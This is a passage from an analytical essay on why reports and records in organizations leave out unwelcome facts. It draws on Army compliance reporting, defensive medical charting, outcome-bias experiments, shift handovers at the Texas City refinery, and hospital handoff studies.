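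The chain of reviewers also affects what people put in their drafts. The first reviewer learns of the writer's mistake even if the second one deletes it, so the writer loses the full k while the intended reader becomes less likely to see the warning. In the earlier example, a writer who shared in half of the reader's gain disclosed his mistake when it had a 0.2 chance of being read. Four reviewers cut that chance to 0.08. The left side of the inequality then falls from 14 to about 7, below the 11 on the right, so he leaves the mistake out, and comparing his draft with the final report would show no sign of censorship.

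### False reports of compliance

Superiors also approve units' reports that they have done what they were told to do. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), both retired officers and professors at the U.S. Army War College, argue that Army officers routinely lie in these reports. They cite a 2002 count in which company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012, the Army's Inspector General examined companies preparing under the Army's deployment cycle at 16 locations and found none where the companies could complete all the required training and administration.

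To find out what officers report in this situation, Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of them, including captains at two Army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff and former battalion and brigade commanders. This was not a sample survey, and they don't count how many officers admitted what, so their work can't show what share of Army reports is false. Many officers at first denied ever misreporting anything. Hints that they had usually emerged after about 20 minutes, sometimes under pressure for specifics. That pressure may have led some to exaggerate, but the officers were admitting to conduct that could damage them, and many gave details. One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that every member had a certificate.

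The chain of approval can make a report false even when nobody has anything to hide. One colonel's brigade commander had to submit a situation report on Fridays, so battalions reported on Thursdays and companies on Wednesdays. The companies therefore had to describe events that hadn't happened yet, and everyone up to the battalion commander knew it.

Staff officers in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they didn't trust the compliance data either, but honesty remained just as risky for the units. When every other company reports 100 percent, a commander who truthfully reports 85 percent looks like the only one who failed. The more of his rivals lie, the more he loses by telling the truth.

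Some information went missing because reporting it was too much work. In Afghanistan and Iraq, every contact with the enemy required a "storyboard", a slide narrative of the incident. A senior officer said people left contacts unreported because they considered the storyboards useless and wanted to avoid the hassle. A captain with only four hours between missions began pasting in old storyboards whenever a new incident looked similar. An officer who had made hundreds of storyboards couldn't say where any of them went. Blame plays little part in these accounts. In the inequality, the effort of writing (c) was high, and the chance that a reader would use the report (r) seemed close to zero.

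Officers described more careful reporting when they could see its use. One said that soldiers were prompt and accurate when they called for a casualty evacuation or declared that they were under fire. Another took much more care with figures that his commander would see than with figures that would go to a staff and not be seen again. These are self-reports, but they fit the idea that writers take more care when they expect someone to act on what they write.

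False compliance reports and softened lessons need different remedies. A certificate for a course that a soldier never took is false, and a few questions to the soldier would expose it. Wong and Gerras recommend fewer requirements, more sampling and auditing in place of signatures, and leaders who accept an honest report of 85 percent compliance. Fewer requirements would do little to stop someone from softening a lesson because it embarrassed a colonel. The softened lesson may contain no false sentences, and an auditor would have to know what had happened to notice what was missing.

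Most of the evidence in *Lying to Ourselves* concerns compliance, but one example is closer to a self-serving lesson. American commanders regularly assessed how ready their local partner forces were to fight. A colonel said the ratings dropped when he arrived and rose when he was about to leave, and Wong and Gerras often heard similar accounts. A rise over one tour could reflect real progress, but a drop whenever a new American unit takes over is harder to explain unless each commander wanted a low starting point and a high finish.

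Concern for other people can also lead to a false report. After a bomb injured a platoon leader and his replacement, a captain changed the recorded distance between one of them and the blast. He feared that the true figure would force an evacuation and leave his soldiers without a leader during a handover. The change misled the people responsible for that officer's medical care.

### Reluctance to carry bad news

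Experiments on students suggest that people hold back bad news even when they didn't cause it and have no career at stake. In Rosen and Tesser's *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), students learned that another participant should call home about very good or very bad news. The students were more likely to mention the call without saying what kind of news it was when the news was bad.

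In a 1987 experiment, Bond and Anderson asked students to tell someone how he had done on a test. The students were slower to announce a failure than a success when the test-taker could see them, but not when he couldn't. This suggests that the reluctance is at least partly about how the messenger appears to others. Dibble and Levine found a similar delay in 2010.

None of these messengers was writing to a superior, and hesitating for a few seconds is very different from deleting a paragraph. Still, the experiments suggest that people in an approval chain would leave out some bad news even if none of them feared for their promotion. Written reports might help, because the writer doesn't have to watch the reader's face, but they may also make lying easier. Wong and Gerras argue that officers who would hate to lie to their superior in person about training that never took place are more comfortable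 ticking a box to report it as done.

### Raw interviews and a delayed history

Readers can rarely compare an official account with the material behind it. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US watchdog, interviewed hundreds of people for a series of lessons-learned reports. After a three-year legal fight, the Washington Post obtained notes and transcripts of more than 400 of these interviews and published them in December 2019 as *The Afghanistan Papers*. The Post reported that SIGAR had left the harshest criticism out of its published reports. In one interview, Douglas Lute, a general who had advised two presidents on the war, said that the United States had not understood Afghanistan or known what it was doing there.

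John Sopko, the inspector general, denied suppressing criticism. He said the interviews took three years to release because his staff was small and other agencies had to check the documents for secrets. The published reports were also critical. One from 2018 concluded that gains in stabilizing Afghan districts rarely outlasted the presence of foreign troops and civilians.

The comparison is limited evidence of sanitizing. SIGAR's staff may have left out an interviewee's sweeping opinion because they couldn't document it, or because they were writing about a program and not the whole war. It would be stronger evidence if specific claims that other evidence supported had disappeared between drafts.

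The Army published its history of the Iraq War late. General Ray Odierno, then the Army's chief of staff, commissioned it in 2013, and its authors had a draft by 2016. In October 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that the study had stalled, partly because of concern for the reputations of senior officers. The Army said it intended to publish, and the study appeared in two volumes in January 2019. It was openly critical and concluded that Iran seemed to be the war's only winner.

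Some of the delay may have been legitimate, since a history of more than a thousand pages that draws on military records takes a long time to clear. But delay can serve a nervous reviewer nearly as well as deletion, and he doesn't have to defend any change to the text. By the time a finding appears, the officers it criticizes may have retired and the units that needed it may have deployed without it.

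### The quality of Air Force reports

Two recent theses examine how well the Air Force's reports work for their readers. Messer used a questionnaire and interviews to study Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport and tanker aircraft. He found that reports were mostly unavailable to people who asked for them, and that contributors rarely heard whether anyone had analyzed what they sent. *Don't Waste My Time*, a 2021 paper by Ryan Wells that Messer built on, found that people often didn't know where to find the reports and relied on emails and personal requests.

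These findings point to a reason other than fear for writing a brief, vague report. A writer who expects nobody to read his report has no incentive to spend an afternoon on it. A reviewer can't easily tell a rushed report from a sanitized one, because both are short, general and free of awkward detail. Neither Messer nor Wells set out to compare reports with an independent record of the same events, so their work doesn't show how many unwelcome facts are missing.

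Messer recommends a standard template with enough flexibility for local needs. He cites a complaint from earlier work that one organization may produce several reports on the same incident with wildly different content. These differences make it harder to count problems across hundreds of reports, but they could also be useful, because a fact that one writer left out may appear in another's account. If a superior reconciles the accounts before filing them, later readers can't check one against another.

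Blakely, Reyes and Napier (2024), in *Optimizing After Action Reports in Air Force Contracting*, studied reports by the staff who buy goods and services for the Air Force, including on deployments. They designed a template and tested whether AI tools could extract useful findings from the text. They conclude that better reports also require training, central data systems and support from leaders. Text analysis could help with the problem Messer describes by making it possible to use reports that nobody has time to read. But it can't recover a finding that a reviewer has removed, and it might make the remaining findings look more representative than they are.

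### The case for review

Some findings shouldn't go straight into a database with thousands of users. A report that a vehicle's armor fails at a certain angle would help an enemy more than it would help the next unit. Messer acknowledges that poor access to reports may sometimes be deliberate, because a leak is more likely when more people can open them.

Writers also make honest mistakes. A soldier who saw only part of a firefight may blame the wrong radio, and other units could then replace equipment that works. The U.S. Air Force asks the experts who validate observations to look for root causes and to contact the writer if something is unclear. Both steps can improve a report.

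Another reason is fairness to the people involved. An officer accused of a bad decision may be on another continent when the report comes out, with no chance to give his side. The U.S. Army requires its lessons-learned publications to safeguard the "identity and performance of individuals and organizations". Readers lose nothing if a report leaves out the name of a captain who sent his trucks down an unchecked road, and the next captain may be more willing to report such a decision. Hiding how a whole organization performed could do more harm, because a reader who can't tell how badly the convoy went may not see why he should check the road.

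A good reviewer removes more wrong findings than right ones, but a long chain of good reviewers can still do harm. Suppose that 80 of 100 unwelcome findings are right and 20 are wrong, and that each reviewer passes 95 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The first reviewer removes 14 wrong findings and 4 right ones. Three more reviewers with the same skill remove nearly all of the 6 remaining wrong findings, but also about 11 right ones.

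Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong finding could do. For a claim that would ground a fleet of aircraft, a second or third opinion may well be justified. For most lessons, it would make more sense for one expert to check accuracy and for a security officer only to remove secrets. The writer's commander could add a dissenting comment to a finding but not delete the finding.

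## Records that can be held against their writer

Even when no superior edits a record, the writer may have in mind that somebody could read it later to decide who was at fault. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel noticed this in the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles. He wanted to know how the clinic chose which applicants to treat, and coders searched the patients' folders for the answer. The search went poorly, as Garfinkel (2000) describes in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a chapter from his 1967 book. After a first attempt, his team began to require coders to have a degree in sociology, let them draw inferences and urged them to search hard, but many of the answers still weren't in the folders.

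Garfinkel argued that the clinic had good reasons for keeping bad files. Recording a patient's occupation takes a few minutes today, and nobody knows whether anyone will ever use it. He also argued that the clinic's folders worked more like the papers behind a contract than like a bank ledger, whose entries a stranger can read and add up. Staff could use the folders to show that they had given the patient the care they owed him. Brief, vague remarks serve that purpose well because staff don't know in advance what someone will ask about a case, and a vague remark fits several later accounts of it. A researcher can't fill in the rest the way a colleague who knows the clinic can.

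Garfinkel studied one clinic and inferred the purpose of its folders largely from what they contained. Busy staff with no thought of blame would also leave many boxes empty. His argument is more convincing for the remarks about treatment, where the staff took the trouble to write something but still left its meaning open.

### Defensive charting

Doctors and nurses chart defensively when they write partly for a future lawyer or investigator. They may add normal findings, the risks they explained to the patient, and the exact time they called a senior colleague. They may leave out doubts, guesses about what went wrong, or disagreements on the ward. A nurse who writes "doctor called 02:10, 02:25 and 02:50" has protected herself and helped any later inquiry, but the nurse on the morning shift mainly needs to know the patient's blood pressure and what the doctor decided.

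Much of the talk about defensive charting rests on anecdote, but *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl et al., 2019) compared charts with what doctors actually did. Observers followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters. They could confirm only 38.5 percent of the body systems that the doctors had charted as asked about, and 53.2 percent of those charted as examined. Fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason for the gap. American insurers also paid doctors partly according to how much they documented, and charting software can fill in standard text at a click.

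In *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes*, Delbanco and colleagues (2012) studied 105 primary care doctors who let patients read their notes online. The share of doctors who reported changing what they wrote ranged from 3 to 36 percent. Some of these changes may have been defensive, since a patient can complain or sue. Others may have been kind, such as using a gentler word for obesity. The doctors were reporting on their own habits, so an outsider might have counted more changes or fewer.

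Neither study isolates the effect of the fear of blame. To do that, researchers would need to compare charts with recordings of the same visits, before and after a change in how easily patients can sue.

### How a bad result changes the verdict

An investigator usually knows how things turned out, which the writer didn't know when he acted. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether knowing the outcome affects how people judge a decision when they have all the information the decision-maker had. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated 15 such cases on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They rated the physician's decision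 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Across the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Each student saw both versions of a case, well apart, but many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. The two ratings were the same in 46 percent of the pairs, the success was rated higher in 44 percent, and the failure was rated higher in 9 percent.

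Students judging a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected their ratings even when he took the $200 instead. They rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have won.

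Professionals also judge the same care more harshly when the patient is hurt worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 accounts of anesthesia complications and wrote a second version of each, changing only how badly the patient was hurt. They asked anesthesiologists, the sort of people who review charts after an accident, whether the care was appropriate. The share who said it was fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent.

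Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, so people judged the physician more harshly than the patient only when the patient died. The gaps between success and failure were larger than in 1988, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario and a different design. Neither experiment included people who heard no outcome, so it's unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

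The replication also casts some doubt on the word "bias". Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. In the online sample, only 44 of 705 people said no, and the average answer in every group was above 4 on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Most of these people, then, weren't breaking a rule they accepted. The 44 who did accept that outcomes shouldn't count still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). It makes little difference to a writer whether his reviewer is inconsistent or believes in judging by results.

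### What to write down before anyone knows the result

Baron and Hershey themselves note that outcomes can be fair evidence when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that they are especially useful when decision-makers have reason to deceive their evaluators. In a made-up example of 1,000 operations, doctors decide carelessly on 200, and 30 percent of those patients die, which makes 60 deaths. They decide carefully on the other 800, and 8 percent of those patients die, which makes 64. A reviewer who knows only that a patient died should put the chance of carelessness at 60 in 124, or 48 percent, up from 20 percent before learning of the death.

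A careful doctor can protect herself from this inference by writing down the patient's risk, what he wanted and why she agreed to operate. The reviewer can then judge her reasons directly. She has to write them down before the operation, because reasons added after a death look like excuses. A careless doctor has no good reasons to give, so she is better off with a vague chart. The threat of blame therefore leads some writers to record more and others to record less.

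But the experiments suggest that good reasons won't protect her completely, since people marked decisions down after failures even when they knew the odds. Writing down a doubt may even make things worse. Baron and Hershey asked 41 people to rate the importance of arguments such as the risk of death or the hope of a cure. When a physician had chosen surgery, people gave more weight to the arguments in its favor after a success than after a failure. They didn't do so when the patient had chosen, or in cases about medical tests, and Baron and Hershey couldn't explain why. If the effect is real, a doctor who writes "considered waiting because of the kidney result" gives a later reviewer an argument for waiting that will look stronger if the patient dies. The doctor on the next shift would still want to know about the kidney result.

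### Answering for results and answering for reasons

One response is to judge people by how they reached a decision rather than by its outcome. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared the two in experiments on probability judgments, described in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*. They told some participants to expect an interview about how they had reached their judgments, and offered others a bonus for accuracy. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that people who answered for their process were better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 percent likely happened closer to 70 percent of the time.

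Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that people who must answer for results become too anxious to think flexibly, while those who must answer for their process feel safe as long as they can defend what they did. Asking people about their process also directs their attention to how to judge well, whereas demanding accuracy gives them no guidance.

Later experiments narrow the claim. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found that the advantage of process accountability appeared in simple tasks, where each clue adds something on its own, but disappeared in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Much of what a good handover note has to explain is complex in this way. For example, a vibration that is normal at full load may be a warning when the machine idles. Hoffmann and colleagues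 reported no effect in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017).

Patil and colleagues object to applying the laboratory results to organizations for two reasons. First, in most of the experiments, people who answered for their process didn't know what kind of process the evaluator wanted, so they had to think of every objection. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved procedure, defend it and stop thinking, even if the procedure is bad. Second, the experiments tended to treat the two groups differently. People who answered for their process often got an interview with someone interested in their reasoning, while people who answered for results sometimes got only a payment, so some of the benefit of answering for process may have come from being treated with respect. Patil and colleagues suggest that wording can matter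 too, for example asking people to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" instead of asking them to "justify" or "defend".

Timing is also a problem for written records. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that being answerable makes people more self-critical only under fairly special conditions. They must learn that they will be answerable before they form an opinion, and their audience must be well informed, care about accuracy and the process, and have views they can't guess. Once people have committed themselves, accountability tends to make them put more effort into defending what they did. Someone who writes a handover note at the end of a shift has already done the work, and he probably knows his supervisor's views quite well. If he will have to answer for the process, he should be told at the start of the shift.

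Pressure to justify oneself can also distort a record that nobody will use to assign blame. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment that simulated a meeting about advertising copy. An agency's research department tends to respect numbers, while its creative department tends to respect personal judgment. Advertising professionals who had to justify themselves could come to prefer information that their own side would accept over the most accurate information. An engineer and a sales manager may likewise write different after-action reports because each is trying to look competent to the people whose opinion they care about.

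### Explaining good and bad years

In the letter to shareholders in a company's annual report, the people who ran the company describe the past year to investors, who read the letter to decide whether to keep trusting them. Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, examined the explanations in 181 such letters from 1972, when the American economy was growing, and 1974, when it was in recession. Companies attributed bad results to external, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often than they did good results.

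Some of those explanations were surely correct. Oil prices had shot up by 1974, so an airline that blamed fuel costs was citing a real problem. But the asymmetry is suspicious, because outside conditions also help companies in good years and should get some of the credit then.

Even an honest manager might produce this pattern. He plans for success, so when he succeeds he can point to his plan. When he fails, he looks for what interfered with the plan, which is often something outside the company. Bettman and Weitz considered both this explanation and a wish to look good, and their results didn't clearly favor either. The letters alone can't settle the question because they contain only what managers told investors, not what they told each other.

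Blaming outside events does not obviously benefit a company. In *Mea Culpa*, Lee, Peterson and Tiedens (2004) followed 14 companies' letters over 21 years and found that share prices were higher a year later when a company had attributed bad results to causes within its control. Investors may prefer managers who believe they can fix the problem, or perhaps only companies that were already fixing it were willing to take the blame. If taking the blame does raise share prices, managers who keep blaming outside events either misjudge what would help them or believe their own explanation.

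### Near-accidents

After a near-accident nobody has been hurt, so pilots should have less blame to avoid and find it easier to learn. Morris and Moore (2000) used accounts from an aviation reporting system to examine whether pilots who answer to an organization draw fewer lessons about their own conduct from such events than private pilots do. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the two groups fly under different conditions. An airline captain works with a first officer, dispatchers and mechanics, any of whom may have caused the problem, while someone alone in a small plane has fewer people to blame. Professionals also have more training, so fewer of their close calls may come from basic mistakes. A pilot who writes little about their own conduct could therefore be avoiding blame or reporting accurately.

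An experiment can remove these differences. In Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, some participants answered only for their results and others for how they made their decisions. The second group's reactions depended more on how close the outcome had been, for both wins and losses. The experiment measured reactions, not reports, but it suggests why a writer judged by results might leave a near-accident out of the notes if the plane landed safely.

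*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European commercial pilots. Pilots' reporting rates depended on whether the incident came from a slip in performance, a poor decision or a violation of the rules, and there was especially little to learn from when a pilot had made a poor decision. A poor decision is embarrassing to admit and harder to notice than a slip. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude can see the wrong number, but one who chose to continue an unstable approach may still think he was right.

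### Sincere excuses and strategic ones

Throughout this evidence, a writer who blames something else may be protecting himself or may believe what he writes. Lerner and Tetlock ask in their review whether being answerable changes how people think or only what they say they think. Self-protection and sincere error call for different remedies. Suppose the commander whose tanks reached their checkpoint late blames the map, when the cause was his vague order. A promise of immunity can get him to admit this only if he knows it. If he sincerely blames the map, he needs to hear from the drivers who didn't understand him.

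An organization could try to tell whether an account was strategic or sincere by asking for a second one in confidence, after the promotion decisions are over. If the commander now mentions the order, the first account was strategic. If he repeats the story about the map, the test is less conclusive, because he may have come to believe an excuse that he first wrote to protect himself and then kept repeating because others accepted it.

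Recording expectations in advance helps with both kinds of excuse. A commander who wrote before the exercise that he considered the map adequate can't easily blame it afterwards, whether he wants to deceive the reviewer or has deceived himself. This works only for causes that someone thought to mention, and the commander is unlikely to have written that his own order was clear.

### When fear of blame improves a record

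The threat of blame can give people a reason to keep good records. A nurse who expects an inquiry writes down the dose and the time, which the next nurse also needs. Patil and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their process searched for information more thoroughly. In a case study of the UK Royal Air Force, *A study of accountability in two organizational learning frameworks* found that accountability had good effects on one of the organization's learning systems and bad effects on another. So an organization that removed every threat of blame could have fewer excuses in its records but also lose some useful information.

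The threat works best for things whose absence a reviewer would notice. A nurse who leaves the dose box empty knows that someone may ask why, but nobody will notice if she doesn't mention her unease about a patient whose readings all look normal. A hospital that punishes gaps will therefore get more complete forms, perhaps with some false entries, as the emergency physicians' charts suggest. It will hear about her unease only if she thinks that mentioning it won't count against her, whether the patient turns out to be fine or dies.

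## Notes left for the next shift

A handover note can fail even when its writer has no mistake to hide and doesn't expect an investigator to read it. The writer may be exhausted, in a hurry to get home, or wrong about what the next person already knows. At worst, the results can look the same as if the writer had hidden something, as they did at a Texas refinery in 2005.

### The shift change at Texas City

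On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited, causing explosions that killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes what the night shift did with the tower and how much of that the day shift knew.

The tower was 170 feet tall and separated a liquid called raffinate into lighter and heavier parts. Its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The night lead operator began filling the tower after 2 a.m. from a small control room near the equipment. The written procedure called for a gauge reading of 50 percent, but he went to 99 percent. Operators commonly did this because the level usually dropped later in a startup and too little liquid could shut down the furnace. He also filled the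 heat exchangers and piping connected to the tower, then stopped so the day shift could finish the job. He didn't mark the steps he had completed in the space the procedure provided.

Shortly before 5 a.m., about an hour before his shift ended, he briefly described his work to his supervisor and to the night board operator, who was running two other units from the central control room. He then left, and the logbook entry for the night reads "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the unit's name, and to "pack" equipment meant to fill it. Elsewhere the Board quotes the entry as "Packed raff with raff". Neither version gives a level, a valve position or a list of the equipment he had filled.

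The day board operator took over just after 6 a.m. He talked face-to-face with the man he was relieving, but that man hadn't filled the tower and could add little to the log. The day supervisor who knew the unit arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

| Fact | Who knew it at 5 a.m. | What the day board operator learned |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge read 99 percent | The night lead operator | He later saw 97 percent on his own screen and thought it normal |
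| The exchangers and piping were full too | The night lead operator | Nothing, since he took the log to mean only the tower |
| Which startup steps were complete | The night lead operator | Nothing precise |
| Liquid stood at 13 feet, above the gauge's range | Nobody | Nothing |
| A second high-level alarm had failed to sound | Nobody | Nothing |

A more careful note could have supplied the second and third facts in the table, but not the last two. Communication also failed within the day shift, where managers left an early meeting believing that the storage tanks were full and that the startup would not go ahead, but nobody told the operators.

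The day board operator thought he had been told not to send heavy raffinate to storage, so he closed the valve that drained it from the tower. Starting at 9:51 a.m., he pumped in more liquid for about three hours while almost none left. The faulty gauge's reading fell from 97 to 78 percent as the true level rose to 158 feet. He believed the gauge partly because he expected the level to fall as the tower heated up. He also thought liquid was moving from the tower into the other equipment, and the second alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm this. If he had known that the night shift had already filled that equipment, he would have had one less reason to trust the gauge.

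Nobody can say whether that would have been enough. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that the operator's screen didn't show the flows in and out together, that BP hadn't trained operators on the dangers of overfilling, and that a window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use. The operator was running three units at once, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even on a normal day. That left him little time to find the night lead operator and ask what "some raff" meant.

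### Why the log said so little

The Board doesn't report why the night lead operator left early or why the log entry was so short. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 33 days in a row, so fatigue is an obvious possible reason. He may also have wanted to get home, or thought that any colleague would understand the jargon. There is no sign that he was hiding a mistake, since other crews overfilled the tower in the same way.

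Whatever his reasons, BP gave him little incentive to write more. It had no policy for communication between shifts, and it didn't enforce formal handovers or require a logbook record. He would have received no credit for a good entry and, on an ordinary day, no penalty for a poor one. He would be at home when the day shift restarted the unit, so other people would have to deal with any trouble his note caused. The effort of writing is a small term in the disclosure inequality, but it may be enough to deter a tired writer who has so little reason to write more.

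BP did require signatures on the startup procedure, and some of them were false. One supervisor told technicians that there was no time to finish checking the alarms, then initialed the checks as complete. A supervisor also certified that all the control valves worked, despite having heard from operators that one didn't. A trainee signed off many tasks on his trainer's orders without knowing whether anyone had done them. The incentive is much clearer here than in the log, because an honest form would have delayed the startup. As with the Army's compliance reports, requiring detailed log entries might only have produced more false ones.

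An omission at a shift handover contributed to an even deadlier accident on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988. Day-shift workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a plate. When another pump failed that night, operators who didn't know the valve was missing started the first one. Flammable liquid leaked out and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the valve's removal had not been mentioned at the handover. Removing the valve was planned work, so the day crew had no reason to be ashamed of it.

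### Lessons from another refinery

Staff at another BP refinery, Grangemouth in Scotland, had already studied communication between shifts and written a policy to improve it, but Texas City's managers apparently didn't learn from their study. Texas City's own training document gave sound advice, telling each shift to make sure it understood what earlier shifts had done, but nobody enforced it.

Seventeen years after Texas City, on 20 September 2022, a release of naphtha, another flammable liquid, caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The fire killed two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey. As at Texas City, liquid overflowed a tower. It also overflowed a drum meant for fuel gas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists learning from incidents as one of four safety issues, and under that heading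 discusses warning signs from a 2019 incident at the same refinery and the findings from Texas City.

People in Toledo may have known the lesson of Texas City and lacked the equipment or the time to apply it, so a similar accident doesn't prove that they had never heard of it. Still, a lesson from another refinery is easier to lose than a message between shifts. An operator who arrives at 6 a.m. expects somebody to tell him about the night and can complain if nobody does, while no particular person was due to tell Toledo about Texas City on a set day.

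### Meeting again tomorrow

People on neighboring shifts have a reason to write each other careful notes that people at distant refineries don't have. Whoever reads tonight's note may write tomorrow's, and can respond to a careless note by writing a careless one back.

Suppose a careful note takes its writer 10 minutes and saves its reader 30. Two operators take turns as writer and reader, and each writes carefully only as long as the other does. In one full exchange of notes, each spends 10 minutes and saves 30, a net gain of 20. A writer who skips his note saves 10 minutes today but loses the 20-minute gain in every later exchange. If the chance of another exchange is always d, he can expect d/(1 − d) more of them, so careful notes are worth writing when 20 × d/(1 − d) is at least 10, which means d must be at least one in three. Operators who relieve each other every day are far above this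 threshold, while a temporary worker in his last week may be below it.

This counterweight was probably strong at Texas City, because several of the operators had been working every day for about a month, but it still didn't produce a useful note. One weakness was that the night lead operator passed his information through a colleague, so the day board operator never talked face to face with the person who knew the most.

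Readers also have to be willing to complain about bad notes. *Patient handoffs among general surgery residents in Saudi Arabia*, a survey of doctors in training, suggests that many are not. Forty residents said an incomplete handover had led to minor harm to a patient. Of those who said what they did next, 26 discussed it with the resident responsible and 13 did not, often to avoid a confrontation. Colleagues who have to work together again have a reason to keep quiet about bad notes, as well as a reason to write good ones.

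Familiarity can make the notes worse. Dialysis nurses in *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units* said they saw the same patients so often that passing on every detail seemed unnecessary. They also blamed forgetting and busy shifts. One nurse described arriving to find that nobody had told the next shift's technician that a patient was not supposed to get heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. Arora's *Informational Packet on Handoff Work*, a collection of research on hospital handovers, attributes such omissions to people assuming that their listeners know what they know, and assuming it most with the people they know best.

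### Messages that never arrived

Nobody complains about a careless note if neither its writer nor its reader knows that anything is missing. A 2010 study by Chang, Arora and colleagues, included in Arora's collection, measured how often this happens among interns, or first-year doctors, at a children's hospital in Chicago. Each day at 11:30 a.m., an intern finishing a 30-hour shift handed over patients to the next intern. Conditions were unusually good. The interns met in a dedicated room with senior doctors in training present, and they used a written note as well as talking.

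Right after the handover, interviewers asked the outgoing intern to predict what the incoming intern would list as the most important information about each patient. At 1 p.m., they asked the incoming intern for the actual list. Both interns could look at the written note. The lists covered 72 patients.

For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming intern's top item wasn't the one the outgoing intern expected. For 40 percent, the incoming intern didn't mention the expected item at all. Outgoing interns expected an average of 2.6 important items per patient, but incoming interns named 1.6. When the outgoing intern had a reason for an item, the incoming intern failed to mention the reason 60 percent of the time.

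Incoming interns picked up 65 percent of the tasks and 69 percent of the instructions for what to do if something happened, but only 38 percent of the items that were simply facts about the patient. The log entry at Texas City also simply stated a fact. If it had read "The exchangers are full, so don't expect the level to drop," the day shift would have known what to do with it.

These figures measure agreement between two people an hour and a half apart, which is not quite the same as what one told the other. An incoming intern may have heard an item and thought it unimportant, perhaps rightly. The study also covered only one hospital and 19 pairs of interviews. Still, incentives don't easily explain the result. The outgoing interns had no apparent motive to withhold the items, and they believed they had communicated them. A bonus for passing on the most important item would have done little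 to change what an intern did if he thought he had already passed it on.

The incoming interns were satisfied too. On average, they rated the handovers 8.3 out of 10 and how prepared they felt for the night 8.8. Both ratings were higher than the outgoing interns had guessed. A hospital that graded handovers by asking the recipients would have given these high marks. Even with practice, the interns were no better at getting their message across late in the year than at the start.

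### What training and a template can change

If people leave things out because they don't know what a good handover contains, teaching them should help. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested this in nine children's hospital training programs in the United States and Canada. Their program, I-PASS, is named after the five things a handover should include: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions, plans for what might go wrong, and a synthesis in which the receiver repeats back the main points.

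Residents attended a two-hour workshop and spent an hour practicing through role-play. The hospitals built the format into their electronic notes, senior doctors watched handovers and gave feedback, and posters advertised the program. At each hospital, the researchers compared a six-month period before the program with the same months of the year after it. Nurses searched patients' records and staff reports for errors, and two doctors classified each case without knowing which period it came from.

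| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

The study covered 10,740 admissions but had no comparison group, so something else might have improved care over the same period. The rate of unpreventable harm stayed steady, which counts against that explanation, because a general change in the patients or in how nurses searched the records would probably have changed that rate too.

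Errors fell significantly in only six of the nine hospitals, although the quality of handovers improved in all of them. Two hospitals that started with very high error rates account for about two-thirds of the overall improvement. Medication errors, the largest category, hardly changed. Errors in taking a patient's history or in the physical examination fell from 43 to zero. That is a bigger drop than one would expect from better handovers, and it may partly reflect how people recorded or classified these errors.

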